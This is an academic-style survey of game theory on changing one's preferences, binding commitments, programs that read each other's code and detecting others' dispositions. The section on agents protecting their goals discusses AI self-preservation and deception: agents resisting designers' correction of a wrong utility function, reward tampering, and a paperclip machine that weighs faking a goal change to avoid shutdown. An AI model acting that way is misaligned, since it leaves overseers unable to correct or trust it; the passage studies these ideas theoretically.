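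Now suppose Ann will give Bob five marbles only if he comes to hate marbles, and will force them on him once he does. By his original preferences, five marbles are still better than none. But when they arrive, he'll wish he had none. MacIntosh thinks Bob should accept this offer too.

The objection is that a preference can only be satisfied while someone has it. MacIntosh points out that wills and life insurance would then make no sense. People who buy life insurance want their families to have enough money after they die, when they themselves will no longer want anything. If satisfying a preference required still having it, they would be trying to be dead and alive at once. He therefore distinguishes satisfaction from utility, in a special sense of that word. A preference is satisfied whenever its object comes about, but a person gets utility from this only if she still wants the object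 when that happens. A man who inherits the baseball cards he longed for as a child gets no utility from them if he lost interest years ago, although his childhood preference has been satisfied.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* makes a similar distinction about well-being. A theory that bases a person's well-being on her desires can place the value either in the things she wants or in the combination of wanting something and getting it. If the value is in the combination, marbles that Bob hates do him no good. MacIntosh could agree, because his claim is about rational choice. He thinks rational people try to make the world as they now want it, whether or not they'll be pleased with the result.

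A believer in prudence will answer that Bob should also consider what he will want later. MacIntosh replies with the case of someone who now wants to spend all his money on films but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house. If he had to treat both preferences as current, he would prefer films to a house and a house to films, which would make maximising impossible. This argument is too quick, because a prudent person can weigh one preference against the other without holding both. MacIntosh's better reply is that choosing means to one's ends doesn't require giving any weight to ends one doesn't have yet. But someone who gives them no weight is in the position of Parfit's Russian nobleman, whose donations at 20 and 60 cancel out.

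Row doesn't have to settle this dispute, because mutual cooperation gives her 3 by her original preferences and is also what she wants once she has changed. Her position is like Bob's when he comes to want exactly five marbles. So one can accept MacIntosh's solution to the prisoner's dilemma and still think Bob should refuse the marbles he would hate.

A related worry is that if people are defined by what they care about, a player with new preferences is a new person, and Row can't shorten her own sentence by changing. MacIntosh discusses an extreme case in which Christ can prevent an attack on his people only by acquiring the values of the warmonger Dr. Strangelove. If someone rewired Christ's brain against his will, the result might well be a different person. But MacIntosh thinks Christ survives if he changes through his own reasoning and for the sake of what he already values, because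 having beliefs and desires that develop in this way is part of being a person. That is hard to accept for such a complete change of character, but much easier for Row, who only comes to prefer cooperating with one kind of player.

### Whether wanted cooperation is moral

Gauthier wanted to show that it can be rational to be moral, and he understood morality as restraint in pursuing one's own advantage. Row cooperates because she wants to, so one might call her prudent rather than moral. MacIntosh replies that it would be odd to define moral acts as ones that nobody may want to perform. Whether an act is selfish depends on what the person wants, not on the mere fact that she wants it. Row's cooperation goes against her original interest, since defecting would have shortened her sentence, and she now values cooperating for its own sake. MacIntosh contrasts her with the people in Thomas Hobbes's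 political theory, who obey the rules only because they fear punishment.

This shows that people can act morally while doing what they want, but not that Row's new preferences are particularly moral. With the five-part ordering, she would exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and she has no reason to adopt a kinder ordering unless it serves her original preferences better. If MacIntosh's argument works, it shows only that it is rational to treat people well when they would otherwise stop cooperating.

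### Losses in other games

Preferences that help Row against Column may harm her elsewhere. Suppose she gains 1 from his cooperation but loses 0.2 in each of ten later negotiations because she is now softer. Judged by her original preferences, she gains 1 and loses 2, so she should have stayed selfish.

MacIntosh answers that a person should change her preferences no more than the situation requires. Someone facing the toxin puzzle should come to want only the nausea she had to commit herself to in order to earn the million dollars, not nausea in general. The ruler should go on hating harm, except for the harm of retaliating against an attacker whom his readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If he learns that an attacker was going to attack regardless, he shouldn't retaliate, because being ready to retaliate against such people never did any good.

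MacIntosh argues that a person can coherently want this nausea and hate all other nausea, even though the two feel exactly the same, because the preference is for a whole package of the earlier intention, the reward and the illness. A person can consistently like one package and dislike another that shares a part with it.

Such a narrow preference may be hard to acquire, because people's preferences tend to be connected. Someone who learns to want cooperation with like-minded players may become more generous to everyone. MacIntosh compares this to finding out that it is raining, which easily changes many beliefs at once. But this comparison shows only that a large change can be easy, and Row needs a small one. If she can't stop the change from spreading, she has to subtract the resulting losses in other games from what she gains.

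### Why agents usually protect their goals

MacIntosh recognises that people usually serve their preferences best by keeping them, because a player who wants something tends to bring it about. Omohundro (2007) made a similar argument about intelligent machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He predicted that almost all systems that improve themselves would try to protect their utility functions from modification.

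The argument treats an agent's future self as a successor who will work for whatever goals it inherits. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) claims that a robot that cares only about playing chess would resist a new utility function that also valued checkers, because it would then play less chess. If the robot now plays chess for ten hours a day and would spend four of them on checkers after the change, it uses its current utility function to compare ten hours of chess with six. That function gives no value to the checkers games, however much the changed robot would enjoy them.

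*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival.) An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This argument is persuasive when a goal fades, but less so when an agent decides to give the goal up, because the agent still has the goal while it is deciding. If it can see that giving up the goal would serve the goal badly, it is choosing the worse option by the only standard it has at that point.

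### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out the conditions under which an agent would protect its goals. In one of their models, each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later utilities by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. If it gets the same utility u at every step, the total is u/(1−γ).

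What the agent does depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts that it will act on whatever utility function it has given itself.

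Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that scores every possible history as 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program averages 0.6 per step by playing well. If it made the replacement, it would have no reason to play well and would average only 0.1 by its original function. The table shows how each kind of agent would value the two options.

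| Agent | Keeping its utility function | Replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| **Ignorant** | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| **Realistic** | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent judges its future by the scores it will give itself after any change. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always returns 1, the maximum score, is optimal for it in every situation. The ignorant agent correctly judges the future by its original utility function, but it doesn't foresee that changing itself will make it play worse, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that begins by choosing optimally will change itself only in ways that serve its original utility function equally well, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

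An agent that judges by its current utility function loses most of its reasons to change its goals, because it can't gain anything by lowering its standards. But if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. The proof also doesn't rule out that the agent might tamper with the chess program to get the reward without winning.

MacIntosh's players are realistic agents in this sense. Row judges the future by her original preferences and foresees that she'll act on her adopted ones, yet she has reason to change. Realistic agents have no such reason in Everitt and colleagues' model, which assumes that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. They think this is reasonable if the outside world has no access to the agent's internals. Changing its utility function can then affect the world only by changing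 what the agent does, and an agent with different goals can't serve the current goals better than one that keeps them. The assumption fails in the two-step game, where Column sees Row's preferences and cooperates because of them.

### When others respond to what an agent wants

Judged by Row's original preferences, Column's response to her change of preferences raises her payoff by G, and acting on her new preferences lowers it by L. She should change if G is greater than L plus any payoff she gives up to make the change. Column's switch from defecting to cooperating would raise her payoff from 2 to 4 if she defected, so G is 2. But her new preferences lead her to cooperate too, which lowers her payoff from 4 to 3, so L is 1 and she gains 1 overall.

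Row cannot get 3 by behaving like a cooperator while keeping her selfish preferences, because Column responds to her preferences. The behaviour that gets her 3 therefore includes changing them.

An agent should protect its goals whenever G is too small. G is too small when others can't see what the agent wants or don't care, or when the agent is so powerful that their treatment of it hardly matters. It is also too small when the agent can win the same cooperation with less loss, for example through an enforceable contract or a reputation it needs to keep. The case for changing is strongest when others would treat the agent very differently and its new goals would still serve the old ones fairly well.

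*Rational agents have universal drives* describes several exceptions of this kind but treats them as rare and artificial. A system facing shutdown may accept different goals if shutdown would be worse for its present ones. A defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting somebody's products.

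Suppose a machine cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Its operators want to keep running it because it will make them rich, but they're afraid it will one day turn them into paperclips. The machine could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep this promise once it was strong enough to resist them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the operators' wishes, and it lets them inspect the result.

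Suppose the machine would make 100 million paperclips if the operators let it run unchanged, 10 million if it changed, and none if they shut it down. If they're certain to shut it down otherwise, it gains 10 million paperclips by changing. It might instead keep its old utility function and risk being shut down, either openly or while pretending to have changed. Its expected number of paperclips is then 100 million times its chance of surviving unchanged, so changing is better only if that chance is below 10%. If a milder change would satisfy the operators and still let it make 50 million, changing would be better whenever the chance was below 50%.

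Later the machine becomes strong enough to ignore the operators. It would turn them into paperclips if it still had its original utility function, but it no longer wants to, for the same reason that Row doesn't want to defect after Column has cooperated. Omohundro's argument now applies to its new goals, so it has reason to protect them. It may even search its own code for anything its earlier self hid there to bring the old goals back.

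The example assumes that the operators base their decision on what the machine wants, that they can tell a real change from a fake one, and that the machine has no easier way to win their trust. It also assumes that one change is enough. A series of changes can be disastrous by the machine's original goals, even if each change is an improvement by the goals the machine has at the time.

Suppose the paperclip machine had instead formed an alliance with a machine that cares only about thumbtacks, and that both adopted a utility function giving half the weight to each product. A much stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If they refuse, there will be 10 million paperclips and 10 million thumbtacks. If they agree, there will be no paperclips and 50 million thumbtacks. By their shared utility function, refusing is worth 10 million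 and agreeing 25 million, so they agree. The paperclip machine ends up with no paperclips, although both changes to its preferences were rational.

The machine could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any further change that would reduce the number of paperclips. But an ally would then have to consider whether that aversion might one day lead the machine to abandon the alliance. The more the machine's new goals depend on its old ones in this way, the less trust it gains by adopting them.

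## What commitment changes

If Row could bind her own move, she might not need new preferences. She would still rank the outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1, but she would leave the choice to something she can't overrule, such as a machine, a contract or a hired agent. Whether she gains depends on whether she promises to cooperate unconditionally or only on some condition, whether she can take the promise back, and whether she commits alone or in an arrangement that takes effect only if Column joins.

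An unconditional promise to cooperate makes her worse off for the same reason that unconditional altruism does. Even if she is certain to keep it and Column knows this, he still does better by defecting, so she gets 1 instead of 2. Neither player therefore has a reason to make such a promise, apart from the usual complaint that neither would have a reason to keep it.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, report a more general result by the economist Ludovic Renou. In some games, a player gains by unconditionally giving up some of her moves, because this removes a threat that kept others from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, no such commitment leads to mutual cooperation, because defecting is Column's best reply to whatever Row commits to.

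A promise that Row can revoke after Column has moved is useless to her, because he knows she will revoke it. Revoking does no harm if he learns of it in time to change his own move, as in McClennen's game with a referee.

### When one player moves first

If Column moves first and Row is free to choose her reply, both defect, like Hume's two farmers. If Row instead binds herself to copy Column's move, he gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so he cooperates, and she gets 3 instead of 2. Only the second mover can gain in this way, because if Column binds himself to cooperate, Row defects and he gets 1.

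A strong enough dislike of exploiting people who have trusted her would serve Row as well as a binding device. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that much of human morality works like this. A person loses something by acting unselfishly, but being committed to it can benefit her, because other people then treat her differently. They think researchers have concentrated too much on the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, and that commitment explains more about human behaviour in games where people move in turn.

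One example is a trust game. The first player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to the second, which doubles them to 6. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first keeps the money and the second gets nothing. If the second player is committed to returning 4, the first sends the money and ends up with 4, and the second keeps 2. Another example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 4 euros and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Someone who will accept any positive amount can expect an offer of at most 1. Someone committed to refusing less than 2 gets 2, and the gain comes entirely out of the proposer's share.

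In experiments, people return money and refuse low offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that people refuse low offers less often when a computer made the offer, or when the proposer's only alternative was even less generous. They also return more money when the other player chose to send it than when the experimenter gave them the same sum to divide. A fixed degree of altruism or dislike of inequality wouldn't produce these differences, but a commitment meant to influence someone's choice would, because it has no purpose when there is no choice to influence. The theory also covers less admirable behaviour, such as a mafia boss destroying businesses that pay too little protection money.

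This is good evidence that people have motives of this kind, but weaker evidence about how they make themselves believable, a question Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately set aside. They allow that commitment can also produce cooperation in the simultaneous dilemma, but it is harder there. In a sequential game, the second mover can see what the first mover did, so she doesn't need to know anything about his character. In the simultaneous game, both players have to judge each other in advance.

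### Commitments that depend on each other

When the players move at the same time, Row can't make her promise depend on what she sees Column do, but she can make it depend on what he has promised. Suppose each signs a statement that reads "I will cooperate if, and only if, the other does". Both keep their word if both cooperate, but also if both defect. This is the circularity problem again, with promises in place of preferences. A worse problem arises if Row promises to do whatever Column does and Column promises to do the opposite of whatever Row does, because they can't both keep their word.

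One way out is a joint plan that becomes binding only once everyone accepts it. Zhu and colleagues study a procedure in which each player first proposes a move for herself. Both players then see the two proposals and say whether they accept them. If both accept, they must carry out the proposals. Otherwise, each is free to choose any move.

Suppose both have proposed to cooperate. If Column accepts, Row gets 3 by accepting and 2 by refusing, because after a refusal both defect. If Column refuses, Row's answer makes no difference. So she can safely accept. She also can't trick him by proposing to defect, because he would refuse a plan that gave him 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game, and that it is better for both players than any other equilibrium. But the procedure needs something that can force both players to carry out the plan.

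### Programs that read each other's code

The players can also avoid the circle by submitting computer programs that play for them and can read each other's code before choosing a move. A program is a definite text, so it is clear what each player has committed to. Moshe Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this game a *program equilibrium* in 2004, though J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described the basic idea in the 1980s.

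The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. (A program can contain a description of its own code using a standard trick called quining.) If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot defects, so Row gets 2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

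However, CliqueBot is fragile. If Row's copy contains an extra comment or is written in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. The players could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write it in advance.

A more flexible program might predict the other program's move by running it, and then copy that move. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues instead describe FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the rules of proof never allow a false conclusion, no program can exploit FairBot.

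It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like another circle. The answer comes from *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". According to the theorem, it can then prove X itself. (The theorem applies to systems that include ordinary arithmetic.)

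Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Column's does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of B, Row's program finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
2. If there is a proof of A, Column's program finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get from it a proof of A and a proof of B. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true.
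4. The formal system can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof doesn't depend on how the programmers wrote their code, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but the result still holds for programs that check only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this version in the proof-checking language Lean.

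Duclaux and colleagues also studied a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs both defect if their search is long enough, although one might expect them to cooperate more readily than FairBot. They show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps their moves. The trusting program is FairBot with the two words swapped, so two trusting programs defect because two FairBots cooperate. Each searches for a proof that the other will defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one. When FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and gets 4, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 1. MacIntosh's players did better by trusting like-minded people when they had no evidence against them, but a program that searches for such evidence in this way can cause the defection it is looking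 for.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that cooperate with everybody, which is a weakness from a selfish player's point of view because it gets 3 when defecting would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows Row's payoff for each pair of programs.

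| Row's program | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column's CliqueBot | Column's FairBot | Column's PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always defects** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot behaves much like a player with Sen's assurance ordering, and PrudentBot behaves much like a player with MacIntosh's ordering. It was unclear whether those two players would cooperate with each other, but FairBot and PrudentBot do.

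Barasz and colleagues offer a facetious example in reply to people who think PrudentBot is mean for defecting against unconditional cooperators. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start a serious outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The virus can therefore be described as an unconditional cooperator, yet few people feel they should repay it by infecting their friends.

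No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because whatever Row submits, Column could write a program that cooperates with every program except hers. Barasz and colleagues also stress that the setting is artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the proof searches could take impossibly long. They regard their theorems as showing that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

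### Simulation and learning

Proofs are especially hard to find when the other program is a large neural network. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) therefore return to running the other program. They start from an earlier proposal by Oesterheld, in which the program ends the regress by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move.

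If ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program, it starts a chain of nine simulations on average. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both players cooperate. Against a player who always defects, the program cooperates a tenth of the time, so the defector gets 2.2 on average, less than the 3 available from cooperating.

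In the running example, this works for any ε up to 1/2. That limit matches the condition for cooperation in the repeated game, where δ had to be at least 1/2, because the chance 1−ε of another simulation plays the same role as the chance δ of another round.

With three players, the chain of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, from which each program can work out how many imaginary rounds came before. A program simulates the others only at earlier rounds, so the simulations stop at the first round. It can also check all the earlier rounds to find who defected first and punish that player. Without a shared source of randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain some outcomes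 that programs like CliqueBot can.

Reading code can also change what selfish players learn to do. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player adjusts a number that makes her more likely to cooperate. The other player's behaviour responds to this number too, γ times as strongly as her own does. Near the point where both cooperate half the time, a selfish learner moves towards cooperation if

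γ > (T+P−R−S)/(R+T−P−S) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Row gains twice as much from Column's cooperation as she loses by cooperating herself, so becoming more cooperative benefits her if he increases his cooperation by more than half as much as she increases hers. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, networks that began with no response didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

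Language models can interpret code approximately, without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them this way to let one program respond to what another appears to do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models could predict whether each of 239 strategies would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model tested, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

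Players who can read each other perfectly can still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose programs must agree on a meeting time. Each person has a different favourite slot, and a third slot is acceptable to both. If each expects the other's program to give way, both may submit programs that accept only their own favourite, so no meeting takes place. The same could happen in the prisoner's dilemma if each player's program will cooperate only 60% of the time with a partner who always cooperates.

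DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a renegotiation clause. The program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their demands. If the result would be bad for both, and the other program has a matching clause, both switch to a better outcome specified in advance. Players should usually be willing to add such a clause if they don't expect others to treat them worse for having it.

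### Hired agents and side payments

In 1991 the economists Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that people who hire agents under publicly known contracts can achieve cooperation that they couldn't achieve by playing for themselves. Suppose Row pays her agent a fixed fee if her own payoff is at least 3, and nothing otherwise. If Column's agent cooperates, Row's agent earns the fee whether he cooperates or defects, so he is willing to cooperate. If Column's agent has the same kind of contract, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between the agents.

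Row can't do better by openly paying her agent to defect. Column's agent would read the contract and know he would miss his fee whatever he did, so he would have no reason to cooperate. If he defects, Row gets 2. But she would gain by publishing one contract and secretly promising her agent a bonus for defecting, so Column has to be sure there is no second contract. Delegation is close to a change of preferences, except that Row hires someone with the preferences she needs instead of acquiring them herself.

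Players can also change each other's incentives by promising payments. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, study promises that depend on how the game turns out. Suppose utility works like money, and each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
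| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If each player promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, cooperating is the dominant move for both, and the two payments cancel out. Row also gains if only she makes this promise. Column then cooperates to earn the 1.5, while she defects and gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 instead of 2. If he has already made the promise, making it too raises her payoff from 2.5 to 3. This promise gives Column a reason to change his move, which an unconditional promise to cooperate did not.

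Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had shown that such promises can do harm when players have a wider choice of contracts. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a lopsided game of chicken. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if neither does. Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. The payment is so large that Row is now certain to go straight, so Column has to swerve. Row gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, but their total falls from 3 to 2.

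Geffner and colleagues prevent this by making the players promise payments in small instalments and letting either player stop the process after any round. No single instalment can change the game much, so the players can still fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone tries a trick. They prove that, with few exceptions, the players can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves each better off than the original equilibrium. Other equilibria also exist, so the procedure doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

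### Deliberately coarse preferences

Row could treat herself as she treated her agent, and stop caring about the difference between 3 and 4. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who deliberately lump neighbouring payoffs together. If Row regards 3 and 4 as equally good, she is willing to cooperate with a cooperator. She still defects against a defector, because she prefers 2 to 1. When both players have these coarse preferences, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

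Row also gains nothing by going back to her original preferences. She would then defect, Column would respond by defecting to avoid getting 1, and Row would get 2. This holds only if Column can notice the change. Halpern and colleagues find that if players hardly ever see each other's preferences, making those preferences coarser leads only to equilibria that the original game already had.

Coarse preferences fall between a binding commitment and MacIntosh's solution. Like a binding commitment, they work by giving something up, though the player gives up a distinction between outcomes rather than a move. Like MacIntosh's solution, they change what the player cares about, but much less drastically. MacIntosh's player prefers 3 to 4 with a like-minded partner, whereas a coarse player never prefers a lower payoff to a higher one. Halpern and colleagues think this makes their assumption more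 realistic. Students may well regard two marks in the same band as equivalent, but they rarely prefer the lower one. Coarse preferences are also easy to express in words such as "fair" or "unacceptable".

The drawback is that a coarse player is indifferent between cooperating with Column and exploiting him, so the slightest extra reason to defect could change her choice. A player with Sen's assurance ordering is more reliable because she prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting him.

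### Whether a change of preferences is still needed

If Row and Column can make binding conditional commitments and check each other's, they don't need new preferences. Two FairBots with selfish owners get 3 each, the same as two of MacIntosh's players. MacIntosh objected that someone whose disposition works like a mechanism doesn't cooperate voluntarily. That objection matters to a philosopher who wants to show that cooperating is rational, but not to Row, who only wants a shorter sentence.

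A contract that binds Row's move in one game also leaves later games unaffected, so Row avoids the losses that a change of preferences can bring in later negotiations. Coarse preferences can lead to large losses, since a player who regards everything from 3 upwards as good enough may settle for 3 in a later game where she could have had 10.

Commitments are also usually easier to check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that people can inspect and test a submitted program, and sometimes formally verify it, whereas the weights of a neural network are opaque. Human motives aren't much easier to read. But Column also has to know that the program he has inspected is the one that will play. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap her program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game,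 which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Their example is a player who tests the other's program on a fixed set of inputs and so learns nothing about how it behaves on other inputs.

Preferences have an advantage over contracts because they apply even to situations nobody foresaw. Suppose Row's contract covers 90% of the situations in which she and Column could help each other, and they both defect in the rest. She then gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. If both had a general preference for cooperating with each other, she would get 3. She gains overall only if the preference lowers her payoffs in other games by less than this extra 0.1. If the situations are hard to foresee, or one side is much better at finding loopholes, the contract may cover far fewer than 90% of them. But general preferences can also misfire in unforeseen situations, as happened to Parfit's threat-ignorer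 when the bomber demanded a coconut, whereas a contract can include an exit clause.

A player who has only bound her move also still has a reason to break her commitment. Once Column has cooperated, Row would gain 1 by escaping, so she would give up to 1 to bribe her agent, tamper with the program or hire a lawyer to get her out. The commitment device has to be strong enough to stop her. A player who has adopted MacIntosh's preferences has no such motive. So a change of preferences is most useful to players who can't write down everything they want to promise, or who have nobody strong enough to hold them to it.

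## How reliably preferences must be detected

The arguments for changing one's preferences mostly depend on the other player being able to see the change. If Column can't see what Row wants, he makes the same move whether or not she has changed. Her new preferences can then affect her payoff only through her own move, and if they lead her to cooperate, her payoff falls by 1. So a selfish player gains nothing from an invisible change in a game she will play only once.

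Row would do better to pretend convincingly that her preferences have changed than to really change them. Suppose Column cooperates with anyone he takes to be like-minded. If Row has really changed and he can see it, she gets 3. If she stays selfish and fools him, she gets 4, and if she fails to fool him, they both defect and she gets 2. If her pretence works with probability m, she can expect 2 + 2m, so she does better to stay selfish whenever m is above 1/2.

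Thomas Hobbes discussed a version of this problem in *Leviathan*, where a "Foole" thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by doing so. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's reply, which compares two arguments. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If they can't tell whether Row is a straightforward or a constrained maximiser, and cooperate with her regardless, she can expect 2 + 2r by being straightforward and 2 + r by being constrained, so the Foole is right. If they can tell, she gets 2 by being straightforward and can expect 2 + r by being constrained, so she does better to be constrained, as Gauthier argues.

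Gauthier accepts that real people fall between these extremes. He calls them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Whether a player gains from constraint then depends on how accurate these judgments are.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier uses two more probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. The second, q, is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet, because he recognises her and she fails to recognise him. In all other cases, both players defect and get P.

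A constrained maximiser gains R−P when she cooperates with another and loses P−S when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, so she can expect

P + rp(R−P) − (1−r)q(P−S).

A straightforward maximiser gains T−P when he exploits a constrained one, so he can expect

P + rq(T−P).

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger. Subtracting P from both and dividing by rq(R−P) gives

p/q > (T−P)/(R−P) + ((1−r)/r) × (P−S)/(R−P).

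Gauthier sets the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0, which gives the same condition in a slightly different form. The first term on the right compares an exploiter's gain with a cooperator's. The second reflects losses from trusting the wrong people, and it grows as straightforward maximisers become more common. In the running example, the right-hand side is 2 + (1−r)/r, or 1 + 1/r.

In a simultaneous dilemma, a straightforward maximiser defects whether or not he recognises his partner, so q is just the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes him for one of her own kind. Gauthier also leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another but isn't recognised, and so cooperates while the other defects. In the running example, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2. If two constrained maximisers each recognise the other with probability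 a, each can therefore expect 2 − a + 2a = 2 + a, with these cases included. We can therefore replace p with the chance that one constrained maximiser recognises another, which is easier to measure in real people.

The table shows how demanding the condition is in the running example. The last column assumes that a constrained maximiser identifies both types equally well.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Share of people she must identify correctly |
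|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |

Even if almost everyone is constrained, p must be at least twice q, because an exploiter gains 2 and a cooperator only 1. The first few constrained maximisers must be much better judges than this. If one person in a hundred is constrained, p must be more than 101 times q.

Gauthier concludes that people should work on their ability to judge others. If someone doesn't gain from constraint because she is a poor judge of character, he thinks the irrationality lies in her "failure to cultivate or exercise the ability to detect others' sincerity". That is reasonable advice for someone who is already constrained, but a straightforward maximiser has just as much reason to practise looking sincere. Whether the condition holds depends on which of them improves faster.

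### A conscience that shows

In a 1987 article, Frank explains how a selfish person might benefit from having a conscience even though others can only partly detect it. He returned to the article two years later in a reply to the economist Joseph Harrington. The article starts from a case of Schelling's, in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but both know that he will have no reason to keep this promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the victim talked.

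A strong sense of guilt about breaking promises would also make the victim's promise credible, if the kidnapper could see it. Saying that he has a conscience isn't enough, since a liar would say so too. But emotions affect people's posture, voice, expression and eye movements, which, like blushing, are hard to control.

In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a detailed review in Japanese, 鵜野 (2021) works through the model with numbers. Honest people never cheat a partner, even when nobody could punish them, and dishonest people always do. Any two people can enter either a joint venture with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or a more limited one that requires no trust. The limited venture pays each of them the same as mutual defection, which is 2 in the running example.

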